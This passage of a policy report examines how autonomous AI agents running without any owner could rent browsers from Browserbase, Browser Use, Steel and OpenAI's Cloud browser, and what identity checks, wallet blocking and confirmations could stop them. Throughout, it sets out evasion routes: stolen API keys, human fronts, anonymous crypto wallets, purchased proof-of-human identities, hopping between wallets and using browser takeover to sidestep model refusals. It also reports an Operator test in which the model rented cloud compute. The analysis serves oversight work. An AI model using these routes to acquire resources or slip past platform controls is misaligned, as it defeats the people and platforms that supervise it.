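Klein has also described a stricter arrangement. TBPN Digest's *Browserbase raises preemptive Series B led by Notable Capital* (2025) summarises a June interview on the technology show TBPN. According to the summary, Klein thought Browserbase could vouch to bot-protection firms for customers who had passed "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that banks make. Those customers would have defined uses and could access only a restricted set of websites.

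The details come from the digest's paraphrase, but the general idea matches what Klein himself said on Latent Space a few months earlier. He hoped that CAPTCHAs would one day recognise good bots through some sort of KYC, and called becoming an "arbiter of good bots" Browserbase's long-term goal. In both interviews he was describing an ambition, and the current plans and terms do not mention KYC checks.

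Restricting customers to particular websites would address ownerless agents more directly than an identity check. Klein told WorkOS about a Browserbase customer that serves clinics taking in patients from hospitals. Its agent logs into healthcare software to approve referrals. If that customer's account could open only the healthcare sites it needed, it would be of little use to an ownerless agent trying to register email addresses or rent servers, and the agent's first attempt to open another site would alert the platform. This restriction would not suit a general assistant, whose users may send it to any site.

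TBPN Digest's *Browserbase founder Paul Klein on building the web browser for AI agents* (2025), a summary of an April interview, reports that Browserbase had used a cruder version of this control, disabling LinkedIn entirely because the spam problem there was too entrenched. Blocking a site for everybody also stops ownerless agents, because the platform doesn't have to know who is driving the browser, but honest customers lose access too.

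The extent and duration of the LinkedIn block are uncertain. In Cerebral Valley's *Browserbase gets AI Agents on the Web*, an interview from early 2025, Klein's example of what customers build was a sales tool that logs into LinkedIn and sends connection requests. In June, two months after the reported block, he warned a conference audience that LinkedIn counts an agent's actions per minute and stops agents that do too much. He may have been talking about agents in general, or Browserbase may have lifted the block by then. Browserbase's terms do not list any blocked sites.

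### What Browserbase tells websites about its customers

Browserbase has made much stronger claims to websites about its customers' agents than its sign-up process supports. It wanted sites to know that an AI with a Browserbase identity "represents a trustworthy human" when it announced its partnership with Cloudflare in August 2025. Browserbase went further in an earlier version of its identity documentation, saying that agents could prove they were legitimate, human-authorised and operating with consent.

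The company also made agreements with firms that help sites identify visitors, including Fingerprint and Stytch. Browserbase said sites could use Fingerprint's device-recognition service to cryptographically identify Browserbase's agents as authorised. Stytch sells login software and offers sites a tool for verifying agents. When Browserbase announced the Stytch partnership, it promised a web for agents that "doesn't have gatekeepers", in which bot operators could join without registering with a particular company. This fits awkwardly with Klein's wish to be an arbiter of good bots, because if nobody has to register, somebody else has to find out whether an agent is acting for a person.

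A signature cannot supply that information, but Browserbase's product page *Your agent needs a passport, not a disguise* describes Web Bot Auth as proof of who an agent is and whom it represents. Browserbase is more careful in its current technical documentation, where it says that a valid signature doesn't grant access and that websites apply their own policies.

Browserbase supports 1Password's Agentic Autofill, which requires a user to approve a personal login in the password manager before the agent can use it. This is good evidence that a person authorised that login at that moment. But Browserbase also lets a customer's program fetch passwords from a 1Password vault, and its Contexts feature reuses a logged-in session in later runs so that the agent needn't log in again. An agent can therefore still be using a login after the person who approved it has lost interest in what the agent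 is doing. AgentKit, a separate tool for showing that an agent has a human behind it, is for sessions bought without an account.

For an ordinary account, the claim that an agent is "human-authorised" rests mostly on the customer's promise at sign-up. The claim that it is "legitimate" has more support on the Scale plan, if the sales team asks the right questions. Cerebral Valley quotes Klein as saying that a good bot typically represents a real user, logs in with that user's credentials, has consent and contributes some value. Bad bots, in his view, scalp tickets, send spam or scrape data for shady purposes. An ownerless agent that does useful work fits neither description, but the signature would present it to a site as a good bot.

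### How an ownerless agent could hold an account

The agent could use a stolen API key. Developers sometimes publish keys by accident, for example in shared code, and an agent with access to a company's files might find one in them. The key would probably give the agent that customer's privileges. A program requests a Verified browser through a single setting when it creates a session, so a key from a Scale account could give the agent the reputation of a customer the sales team had already approved.

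The customer whose key was stolen is the person most likely to notice the theft. Unfamiliar sessions would appear in the customer's dashboard and unexpected charges on the bill, but the charges might be small. On the Startup plan, 1,000 extra browser hours cost $100, and Browserbase advertises that it doesn't cut customers off when they exceed their allowance. The platform could also look for a key that is suddenly used from a new network or to visit different kinds of sites. Browserbase's documentation leaves customers to manage who has keys. Once somebody notices the theft, the customer can replace the key and carry on.

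An agent could instead use a human front, a person who opens an account on its behalf for money, as a favour or without understanding the arrangement. Identity checks don't help much because the person is real. Under Browserbase's terms, the front is responsible for the account, so a victim has someone to pursue, even though that person does not direct the agent. Checking what the account is used for has a better chance of exposing the arrangement, because the front would have to describe a believable business and the sessions would have to keep matching that description.

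The agent may not need a front to open a free account, since an email address is enough. But each free account provides only one browser hour a month, so keeping one browser open for a 30-day month, or 720 hours, would require 720 accounts. The terms ban opening multiple accounts to avoid a plan's limits. A paid account is much more practical. The same 720 hours on one Developer account cost $94.40, which covers the $20 fee and 620 extra hours at 12 cents each, though the agent would have to start a new session every six hours.

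That low cost also makes it easy to leave an agent running by mistake. A start-up might close without cancelling its account, or the only employee who knew about the agent might leave. Under Browserbase's terms, paid plans renew automatically and the company can keep charging until the customer cancels. The agent would use the same key to visit the same sites as before, so software that looks for unusual activity would find none.

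If an ownerless agent's former owner had closed the bank account, a declined card would eventually alert Browserbase. Otherwise, Browserbase would have to ask periodically whether anyone still wanted the agent to run, and its terms don't include such a check. A confirmation link sent by email might not be enough, because an agent with access to the inbox could click it. Browserbase would need a check that the agent couldn't easily pass, such as a call with a known employee or a new identity check.

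Browserbase is increasingly able to shut down such an agent if it does find one. Its pricing page now lists hosting for an agent's program and access to language models alongside the browser, all through one account. An agent that relied on all three would stop completely when Browserbase closed the account. If its program and model were elsewhere, it would lose only the browser and could look for another.

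### Complaints and suspensions

Website owners have no obvious place to report a Browserbase customer. The terms direct all communications to the general support address. Klein and Casper's essay gives a separate trust address, but it is for companies that want to become partners. Browserbase does not appear to have published an abuse form or the tools for website owners that the essay proposed.

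A site also has to know that the traffic came from Browserbase. Web Bot Auth would identify it, but only for customers who have joined the beta. An agent on a Developer account can still hide its origin by sending unsigned traffic through a proxy. Large sites may be able to get help from Cloudflare or Fingerprint, which both have contacts at Browserbase, but a small shop probably could not.

Browserbase does not appear to have published figures on complaints or suspended accounts. It has a commercial reason to act on abuse it knows about, since Cloudflare could remove it from the list of recognised bots. Klein's statement that there was very little known abuse may well have been accurate, but it dates from early 2025, when the company was much smaller. Websites have so few ways to reach Browserbase that it probably hears about only some of the abuse on its browsers.

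## Browser sessions bought with a crypto wallet and no account

Since December 2025, Browserbase has also rented browsers by the minute to programs with a crypto wallet, without requiring an account, name, email address or card number. An ownerless agent with some money therefore doesn't need a stolen key or a person to open an account for it.

These sales use x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase. Fortune (2026) traces the name to 402, the web's old error code for "Payment Required". Customers pay in USDC, a stablecoin that tracks the US dollar, on the Base blockchain. A wallet is a public address with a private key that signs payments, and anyone, including a program, can generate one for free.

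### Buying a session

Browserbase's *x402 quickstart* describes how a program buys a browser session. The program requests a browser for, say, 30 minutes. The server returns code 402 and a payment demand with the amount, currency, network and wallet to pay. The program's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, and the program repeats the request with the signed payment in a header called `X-PAYMENT`. Browserbase then returns a session number, an expiry time and a connection address. The program connects with Playwright or Puppeteer, as an account holder's would. It can buy more minutes with another payment, or end the session early and may get a refund for the unused time.

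An agent can do all of this without a person, including finding Browserbase through the Bazaar, a directory of x402 sellers. *Browserbase Enables Native Agentic Browser Sessions with x402 and USDC* (Leffew, 2025) announced the offer on Coinbase's site on December 22. Browserbase said in its own announcement that agents could now open a browser and submit forms "without human approval or credential management". This is convenient for developers, because the agent would otherwise have to wait for somebody to fill in a sign-up page.

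Browserbase's *x402 protocol integration* suggests the offer for quick prototypes, irregular use and "anonymous usage", meaning sessions without an account or any personal information, and describes it as "No API keys, no KYC". Six months before the launch, Klein had talked about vouching to bot-protection firms for customers who had passed KYC checks, which the x402 offer doesn't require. The offer still appears in Browserbase's current documentation, which lists human verification for x402 sessions.

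### What a session costs

A browser session costs $0.12 an hour, or one cent for five minutes. Running one browser continuously costs $2.88 a day, or $86.40 for a 30-day month, and $100 buys about 833 hours, or nearly 35 days. The same month on a Developer account cost $94.40 in the previous section, so an anonymous customer pays $8 less.

The Developer plan includes proxies and CAPTCHA solving, but it is unclear whether an x402 session has either. The only setting in the documented request is the number of minutes. Browserbase solves CAPTCHAs by default, but this may or may not apply to x402 sessions.

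These prices do little to deter abuse. At five minutes each, the 2,000 abusive sessions in the first section's example would cost $20 in total.

An abandoned agent that pays from a crypto wallet will still run out of money eventually, unless it can earn or steal more. A paid account, by contrast, renews automatically on somebody's card, possibly for years. The agent probably spends far more on its language model than on its browser, so $100 is unlikely to last 35 days.

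Browserbase lists "no fraud risk" among the advantages of x402 payments. Browserbase itself does avoid that risk, because customers can't reverse a stablecoin payment the way cardholders can dispute a charge. But without disputed charges, a platform loses one of the few signs that something is wrong with a customer.

### Standard and Verified browsers

An agent only has to pay to get a standard browser. To get a Verified browser, which account holders can get only on the Scale plan, it must also show that it has a human behind it.

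It does this with AgentKit, a toolkit from Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the World ID identity system. A person first goes to an Orb, a device that scans their irises to confirm that they are human and have not registered before. They then enter a wallet address in AgentBook, a public register on World's blockchain that links wallets to verified people. Both steps happen once. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, World had verified nearly 18 million people when it released AgentKit in March 2026.

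Before each session the agent signs a short message with the registered wallet's key and sends it along with the payment. Browserbase then makes four checks:

1. It decodes the message from the header.
2. It checks that the message has the right fields, has not expired and was written for this web address.
3. It works out from the signature which wallet signed.
4. It looks that wallet up in AgentBook to confirm that it belongs to a registered human.

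If any check fails, Browserbase records the reason in its own logs and supplies a standard browser without telling the agent. It never rejects a paid request over a missing proof, which helps developers whose proof has just expired. But this also means the human check only determines which browser an agent gets and never keeps an agent off the platform.

Browserbase checks the proof only when the session starts, and a session that starts as Verified stays Verified until it ends. According to the quickstart, extending a session requires another payment, with no mention of another proof. One signature might therefore cover a long session, though Browserbase doesn't document how long an x402 session can last.

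The wallet used to pay can also be different from the wallet used to sign. Browserbase presents this as a choice for the customer. It means the verified person and whoever is paying for the agent could be strangers.

Account holders talk to the sales team, but an x402 customer can skip that step if someone has had an iris scan. The scan provides no information about the agent's purpose.

### What the website sees

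Browserbase tells customers that websites see a Verified Browserbase browser, the kind that Scale customers use, and not the wallet address or World ID. A bot-protection partner that has learned to trust these browsers therefore also trusts a session bought with an anonymous wallet, and any abuse from that wallet counts against Browserbase's largest customers.

Standard sessions run on Linux, while Verified sessions appear as Windows machines by default. The partners do not recognise Standard sessions, so an ownerless agent without a proof gets a cheap working browser but probably little reputation.

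Browserbase does not document whether either kind of x402 session carries a Web Bot Auth signature. Standard sessions most likely don't, because the company enables signing per account, on request, and these customers have no account. Its earlier documentation also listed Web Bot Auth and AgentKit as separate layers of identity. It is less clear whether Verified sessions are signed. Cloudflare's directory lists the service as "Browserbase Verified" with an address for its signing keys, which suggests that Verified browsers in general may sign.

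The partners also recognise a Verified browser by its fingerprint, so an agent without a signature would keep some of its inherited reputation. Sites would find it harder to complain, however, because they could not prove which platform the session came from.

### What the proof shows about the agent

Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* claims that AgentKit proves that "a real human is behind this agent", and calls this stronger than the account ownership an API key proves. The cryptography shows only that whoever signed the message holds the key to a wallet that a verified person once registered.

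The agent normally has access to the wallet's key, since otherwise it would need a person's help to sign before every session. It can keep signing after the person has forgotten about it, sold the wallet or died. Browserbase notes that ending a session doesn't remove the wallet from AgentBook, so the wallet stays linked to the person after the job ends.

When World was still called Worldcoin, The Conversation reported allegations that black-market speculators had persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to register for World IDs and then sell them for cash.

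Idena, a blockchain network that gave each person a single identity, is a better-documented case. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows it from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Members passed periodic tests to prove they were unique humans, but hidden pools of accounts soon formed, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid the members for taking the tests. Three entities ended up controlling about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards, according to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024), a forum page about the same paper. Idena could tell people from bots, but it could not tell whether a person was acting for a puppeteer.

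Idena paid its members rewards, which gave the puppeteers a reason to collect as many accounts as possible. An agent that wants a Verified browser has a weaker motive but an easier task, since it needs only one willing person, once. If Browserbase copied Idena and made people renew their proof, say every month, it would catch agents whose owners had lost interest, but not agents that could pay somebody to renew.

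### Limits on each person

Defenders of this kind of proof can reply that it need not be perfect, because human identities, unlike wallets, are scarce. A service can still limit or ban a person without learning who they are. *Personhood credentials*, a paper from August 2024, makes this argument. It also proposes that people who fail to deal with harm done by their verified agents should risk suspension from the service, and that a credential could link many agents to one person without naming them.

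In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer from the World Foundation makes a similar case for AgentKit. He points out that x402 takes no account of who operates an agent, so agents that can pay could buy up scarce goods such as concert tickets. AgentKit lets a seller set a limit per human, however many agents each human has.

Some sellers already set limits per person. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, the search company gives each verified person 100 free searches a month. AgentBook returns an anonymous number for the person behind a wallet, and all of that person's agents share one counter. World ran a giveaway of 500 hats, limited to one per person, and Unchained reported that people could not get more hats by creating more agents.

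Browserbase consults the same register, so it could presumably count sessions per person or refuse a person it had banned, but it doesn't appear to do either. Its documented lookup checks only whether the wallet belongs to a registered human. The company lists abuse prevention among its reasons for using AgentKit, but the only measure it describes is reserving Verified browsers for agents that pass the check.

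A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what Browserbase is giving up. If an abusive customer wants 2,000 five-minute Verified sessions and Browserbase bars each identity after 20, the customer needs 100 identities. In this example, moving money to a new wallet costs half a cent, and a willing verified person costs $30.

| What Browserbase bars | Sessions | New identities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
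| Nothing | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| The paying wallet | $20 | $0.50 | $20.50 |
| The verified person | $20 | $3,000 | $3,020 |

Barring people makes the abuse about 150 times as expensive, while barring wallets is almost useless. The $30 per person is a guess, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it, since the total would be $320 even at $3 per person.

Bans on people apply only to Verified sessions, so a banned agent could still use a standard browser. They also do nothing about an ownerless agent that harms nobody.

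The World engineer said that the next version of World ID would let users replace their keys and recover their accounts. That may make stolen or abandoned wallets easier to deal with, since a person who noticed and cared that an agent was using their identity might be able to cut it off.

Requiring the proof for every x402 session would close the gap between the two tiers, but it would also burden honest customers. Many people do not want a company to scan their eyes, and some governments also object. The Defiant notes that Kenya's High Court ruled World's collection of biometric data there illegal and that Spain ordered it to delete all the iris scans it had collected. World plans to accept other evidence, such as passports with a readable chip.

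### Other platforms that take wallets

Browser Use tells customers that "your wallet is your identity". When a customer first pays from a new wallet, the company automatically creates an account for that wallet, which holds the customer's credit and runs its tasks. The standard software adds $1 of credit at a time by default. A task stops if the credit runs out before it finishes.

The account gives Browser Use a lasting record of one customer, which Browserbase's x402 documentation doesn't describe. Browser Use could review everything done with the wallet and close the account if it found abuse. It still wouldn't know who the customer was, and the same customer could come back a minute later with another wallet. In *Browser Agents Can Now Pay With Crypto*, Browser Use presents the lack of human involvement as the attraction, saying an agent can find the service "on its own and start paying".

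Browser Use also lets customers add credit to an existing account from one or more wallets, and suggests this as an option for agents that have run out of free credit and need to keep going. The payment must come with the account's API key. An abandoned agent would normally still hold that key, so it could keep its account funded for as long as its wallet had money. Anchor Browser's *Coinbase X402* describes a similar arrangement, in which a customer who has run out of credits can pay for a session from a wallet.

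Steel has become more cautious, at least in effect. In the spring of 2026, it sold full browser sessions to any wallet for $0.10 an hour, a little less than Browserbase charged. By October it had replaced that offer with three x402 services, which fetch a page's contents, take a screenshot or make a PDF for one cent a request. An agent paying this way can no longer use Steel's browsers to click through a site, fill in a sign-up form or place an order. It can still copy 10,000 pages for $100 and route the requests through home internet connections.

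Steel doesn't give a reason for the change, which may have been purely commercial. It is still sensible, because a platform can limit the damage done by customers it knows nothing about if it sells them a less capable product.

### Resellers and Stripe's protocol

An agent can also get a Browserbase session without dealing with Browserbase, by using StableBrowser, which starts one for any wallet that pays it $0.10 through x402. The agent then sends instructions in ordinary English, such as "Click the login button", and an AI tool carries them out in the browser. Only the wallet that bought the session can use it.

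StableBrowser, the reseller, knows which wallet bought each session, but Browserbase may know only that StableBrowser bought it. If a site complained, Browserbase could ask StableBrowser to stop serving that wallet, or it could cut off StableBrowser and all its customers. A website has the same choice when it can identify only the platform.

Resale is not necessarily worse than a direct sale, however. If StableBrowser buys its sessions through an ordinary account, Browserbase's terms make StableBrowser responsible for what its customers do. In a direct x402 sale, Browserbase has no account holder to hold responsible.

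Browserbase also accepts the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which the payments company Stripe developed with the blockchain start-up Tempo and launched in March 2026. Tempo's *Pay for browser automation and web scraping* lists a Browserbase address for these sales and includes a prompt for people to give their agents, which ends with "no account needed". It also lists 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service, so an agent whose browser came without CAPTCHA solving could buy it separately, again without an account.

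MPP works much like x402, with a payment demand followed by a payment, but can also take cards. According to Stripe's *Machine payments*, a cardholder can grant an agent a token with a spending limit and an expiry date. That would be quite a good control on abandoned agents, which could no longer pay once the token expired unless somebody issued a new one. Stablecoin payments involve no such cardholder, and Tempo mentions only stablecoins for browser services. Stripe reviews businesses that want to accept stablecoins, but describes no equivalent review of the agents that pay them.

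### Blocking a wallet

A platform that sells browser sessions to wallets can see the wallet's address and, because it runs the browser, which sites the agent visits and what it does there. It can presumably also see the network address the agent connects from. Leffew's announcement shows x402 sales in Browserbase's session history. If a site supplied the time of a visit and the page visited, Browserbase could probably find the session and the wallet that paid for it.

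Refusing that wallet next time is technically easy. OpenSea's *x402 Micropayments* describes how sellers on its digital marketplace can test a condition before they take payment. If the buyer fails the test, the seller's server refuses the request and no money moves. Browserbase could use the same method with a list of blocked wallets, though it doesn't document one.

An agent whose wallet is blocked can send its money to a new one. Browser Use tells customers that a transfer on Base costs a fraction of a cent. Transfers are public, so a platform willing to do the work could trace the money and block the new wallet too. An agent could make this harder by setting up several wallets in advance and funding each from a different source.

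Tracing can also lead to a person, because the companies that handle USDC purchases may know who paid. Many customers buy their USDC with a bank card, and Coinbase offers agents a hosted wallet that a person opens with an email address and can fund with Apple Pay. But the buyer may no longer have anything to do with the agent, and if the agent earned its USDC from other customers, there may be no buyer to find.

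A payment firm could block an abusive wallet from more sellers than a single browser platform could. Base explains that an x402 seller verifies each payment through a facilitator, a service that checks the payment before it settles. Coinbase handles the payments for Browser Use's sales. If it refused a wallet, that wallet could not pay any seller that relies on Coinbase for this service. Sellers have other options, though, since Stripe also supports x402 on Base. A facilitator can see who paid whom and how much, but not what the agent did with the browser, so it would have to rely on the platforms to report abuse. The platforms would need a common standard for deciding which wallets to report.

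Circle, the company that issues USDC, has the strongest power because it can freeze the USDC in a wallet, whichever seller or facilitator the agent prefers. It has mainly used this power for sanctions, court orders and thefts. Having no owner isn't an offence, and an agent that rents a browser for 12 cents an hour is unlikely to attract Circle's attention. An agent would lose everything in a frozen wallet, so one that expected a freeze would spread its money over many wallets.

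## OpenAI's hosted browsers, from Operator to ChatGPT Work

The platforms covered so far rent out a browser and leave customers to supply the AI model that controls it. OpenAI supplies both. A ChatGPT subscriber describes a task in ordinary language, and the model carries it out in a browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI therefore has more ways to stop a bad customer than Browserbase does, although several of them depend on the customer being a person.

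### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a trial for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Operator's model looked at screenshots of a remote browser and responded by clicking, scrolling and typing. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) explains that Operator could fill in forms or put together a grocery order on its own, but asked the user to take over the browser to log in, enter payment details or solve a CAPTCHA. It was also supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. On email and financial sites, Operator used "watch mode", which paused the task if the user stopped watching.

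OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports the tests behind these safeguards. Without safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes in 100 everyday tasks. Five were serious or hard to undo, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation, and it did so in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator also refused 97% of harmful tasks in an internal test, and OpenAI blocked it from some websites. A second model watched the screen for prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or email to take over an agent.

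ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on July 17, 2025, and was available to subscribers on the cheaper Plus and Team plans as well as Pro. It ran on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with a browser, a command line and links to apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), users still logged in by taking over the browser and approved purchases, but they could now schedule a task to repeat, for example every Monday.

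ChatGPT agent kept watch mode. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that required it, and before every financial transaction. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the last version of Operator.

### The Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work

In 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks using a user's apps and the web. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reports that OpenAI was closing its separate Atlas browser on August 9 and moving the browsing features into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The hosted browser in ChatGPT Work, called Cloud browser, comes with all paid plans except the cheapest, Go.

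At launch, ChatGPT's cloud browser could do less than its predecessors. According to the original version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it worked only on public pages. It could look for a restaurant table or ask a business for a quote through a public form, but it did not accept passwords and stopped at any step that required signing in or paying.

OpenAI soon lifted the ban on signing in, on August 25, 2026, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. According to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT pauses at a login page and shows the user a secure form. A separate model checks for phishing, and the password goes straight to the remote browser without reaching the main model. The browser then stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it.

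OpenAI has also lifted its ban on payments, though less completely. It now lists payments among the actions that ChatGPT confirms with the user first, but warns that ChatGPT may not support every transaction.

| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Cloud browser at launch | Cloud browser now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | User takes over | User takes over | Not possible | User fills in a secure form |
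| Paying | User takes over to enter card details | User approves the purchase | Not possible | User confirms, where the site and step allow it |
| If the user leaves | Pauses on sensitive sites | Pauses on sensitive sites | Continues on public pages | Continues until it needs the user |

### How a new product inherits an old one's recognition

When OpenAI launched the Cloud browser, bot-protection companies could already recognise it. The browser signs its requests as chatgpt.com, as the first section described, and OpenAI tells website owners to look for the existing entry for ChatGPT agent. Akamai and HUMAN both list the Cloud browser's traffic under "ChatGPT Agent". Cloudflare gives it the tag `chatgpt-agent` and detection ID 129220581, which site owners can find by searching for "ChatGPT Operator". Vercel calls it `chatgpt-operator`, and sites hosted there need no new settings to allow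 it.

A shop's rule to admit or block the old ChatGPT agent therefore also applies to the new Cloud browser, although no one at the shop decided that it should.

Here, inherited reputation passes between products instead of between customers. This is reasonable up to a point, because the same company runs both products and a site's experience of one is some guide to the other. It also spares users from waiting while thousands of site owners approve each new release. But the entry identifies the company, and the product behind it can change a lot. The approval first passed to a browser that couldn't log in anywhere. A few weeks or months later, under the same entry, that browser could log in and keep working after the user had switched off their phone. Watch mode was part of what sites accepted when they admitted ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI's current instructions for the Cloud browser don't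 mention it.

OpenAI launched its newest agents, dots, on September 29, 2026. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer. They became available to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. If dots also sign as chatgpt.com, some sites may be admitting agents that look for work unprompted under a rule written for an agent that paused when the user looked away.

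A website can recognize the Cloud browser and still block it. OpenAI tells users that each website decides whether to allow the browser, and Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers ban AI agents from their platforms.

### What the launch limits were worth

A good reputation is much less useful to a browser that can't sign in or pay. A site may let it in, but it can't test stolen cards or passwords, take over an account or buy up concert tickets. It can still copy public pages and send spam through contact forms.

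In the model from the first section, an abusive session cost the site $50, so 2,000 of them cost $100,000. Suppose the worst a session can do without logins or payments is waste $2 of somebody's time with a fake enquiry. The same 2,000 sessions then cost $4,000, and the share of abusive sessions at which the site should block the whole platform rises from 0.99% to 20%. The limit therefore makes it easier for a site to accept the platform and gives a dishonest customer less reason to hide there.

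It would constrain an ownerless agent even more, because such an agent needs accounts of its own, for example to rent a server or keep an email address. The model behind Operator was already fairly good at this. In a January 2025 test of whether it could acquire resources, it signed up with a cloud provider and started a powerful machine in 60% of attempts, and in 80% with more detailed instructions. OpenAI still rated the risk as low, because the model failed at other necessary steps, such as getting a language model to run on the machine. Today's models are far more capable, but the launch version of the Cloud browser would have stopped them at the provider's login page.

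OpenAI is now lifting its limit on payments in stages, with a stricter check than it applies to logins. On November 13, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card number. For now it works only in dots. The user reviews the shop, the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean summary, adds that Wallet accepts only US-issued credit cards and rejects debit and virtual cards. Wallet was first available to Pro subscribers in the US, and Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that US Plus subscribers got it on December 2.

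Requiring a person to approve each purchase is a better test for ownerless agents than the iris scan behind AgentKit, which a person does once and can then forget. Anyone fronting for an ownerless agent would have to be available for every purchase. However, OpenAI also plans to let users set a spending limit and approve purchases in advance, and an agent could then keep buying after its owner had lost interest.

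### Model, browser and account in one company

Suppose a customer wants to open 500 accounts at a shop to collect the welcome discount. Browserbase receives only the commands that the customer's own model chooses, not the instruction that would show their purpose. It might notice the repetition, but a shop testing its own sign-up form could send the same commands.

OpenAI sees the customer's request because the customer has to type it into ChatGPT. The model can refuse before it opens a page. If it goes ahead, OpenAI can compare what happens in the browser with the request, and can stop the session or close the account.

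A customer can get around some of this by asking for one account at a time and giving an innocent reason. OpenAI, like Browserbase, would then have to spot a pattern across sessions. Operator's live monitor did not help here either, because it was designed to protect users from malicious websites. According to OpenAI's system cards, misuse by users is handled by a mixture of automated and human review.

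The monitor's false alarms show why it helps to have a person at hand. It caught 76 of 77 attempted prompt injections but wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens (about 0.34%). If those errors were independent, a task that took 100 screens would have had roughly a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. That is tolerable when a user can glance at the page and press continue, but a platform whose customers run thousands of unattended sessions would need staff to do it.

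### An ownerless agent as a subscriber

An ownerless agent running on another model could subscribe to ChatGPT and give it tasks, as a person would. It would need an account, and OpenAI's help index, *All collections*, has entries for signing up with only a phone number and for login checks. The instructions for the Cloud browser require a paid plan in a supported region and don't mention an identity document.

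OpenAI does check the identity of business owners, who must pass a check by the company Persona before publishing information about their business in ChatGPT, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes. A shop that wants ChatGPT to show its products therefore faces a stricter check than the instructions describe for a subscriber who sends a browser to that shop.

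The subscription is also a cheap way to get a recognised browser. Plus costs $20 a month, while Browserbase's Verified browser requires a negotiated contract or a person with a World ID. But usage limits make large-scale abuse more expensive. When ChatGPT agent launched, Plus users got 40 messages a month and Pro users got 400. At one message per session, the 2,000 abusive sessions in the earlier example would have taken 50 Plus accounts or five Pro accounts, at a cost of $1,000 either way. The same number of five-minute sessions costs $20 through Browserbase's x402 offer.

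Confirmations would do little to restrain this subscriber. They exist to stop ChatGPT from doing something the user doesn't want, but here the user is the ownerless agent, which would approve the action. The agent could also keep the page open, as watch mode requires.

The takeover feature is a bigger gap. A Cloud browser user can ask ChatGPT for a link and then control the browser directly, and an agent that can operate a web page could probably use the link as easily as a person. During a takeover, the model isn't choosing the actions, so its training to refuse harmful tasks doesn't help. For Operator and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI promised not to collect what users entered during a takeover, which is right for passwords but also leaves less evidence of misuse. OpenAI could still block websites and limit requests, since it runs the browser.

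OpenAI's design is better suited to agents whose owners have gone away. A subscriber might set up a scheduled task in ChatGPT Work and then forget it or die, while their card continues to be charged. The task would pause the first time it needed a confirmation or a new login, and nobody would be there to respond. But a task that only reads public pages could run for years. Browserbase has no such confirmations, so an abandoned agent there can keep placing orders. Dots fall in between, since their owners can decide in advance what a Dot may do alone.

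### Hijacked accounts

An agent that took over somebody's ChatGPT account would not have to sign up or pay. Since August it might also get access to the user's other accounts, because the Cloud browser keeps its own logged-in sessions. If the user had signed in to their electricity supplier or accounting software, the agent could send ChatGPT there without knowing the password. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, but whoever controls the account can change this to "Always allow".

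The user can't end these sessions from their own browser. According to Notebookcheck, they have to clear the hosted browser's data in ChatGPT's settings, and they may not think to look there. Wallet is safer because it requires the user's face or fingerprint, which a stolen password doesn't provide.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes monitoring for suspicious activity and an optional Advanced Account Security setting with stronger sign-in checks. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code, is also optional. These measures should make hijacking harder, but they depend heavily on users turning them on. As with a stolen Browserbase key, detection depends largely on the real user, who may have stopped using ChatGPT without cancelling.

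### Bans and complaints

When OpenAI launched Operator, it said its moderation systems could issue warnings and "even revoke access for repeated violations". In both system cards, OpenAI commits to acting against users who break its policies. For Operator, those policies prohibited fraud, spam, impersonation and misleading people about whether they are dealing with an agent. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many Cloud browser users it has banned or how quickly.

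A ban disrupts a subscriber more than a user who pays from an anonymous wallet. The subscriber loses the model, the browser and any saved sessions, and needs a new account and probably a new means of payment to return. That is still a modest obstacle, and the listed grounds for a ban don't cover an ownerless agent that uses ChatGPT for harmless tasks.

OpenAI also has to learn about abuse that its own systems miss. Its allowlisting instructions explain how website owners can let the Cloud browser in and fix accidental blocks, but not how to report a user. The signature also names chatgpt.com whichever subscriber is using the browser. This may be improving for purchases. PyTorchKR reports that OpenAI's merchant guide asks merchants to have their fraud systems read information about the user from the `Forwarded` header, which Cloudflare wants platforms to use to name the company behind a request.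 If that information stays the same between visits, a shop could refuse one ChatGPT user and keep serving the rest. In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, Pogorelec (2026) warns that merchants' fraud filters may still block legitimate Wallet purchases.

### OpenAI's models in other companies' browsers

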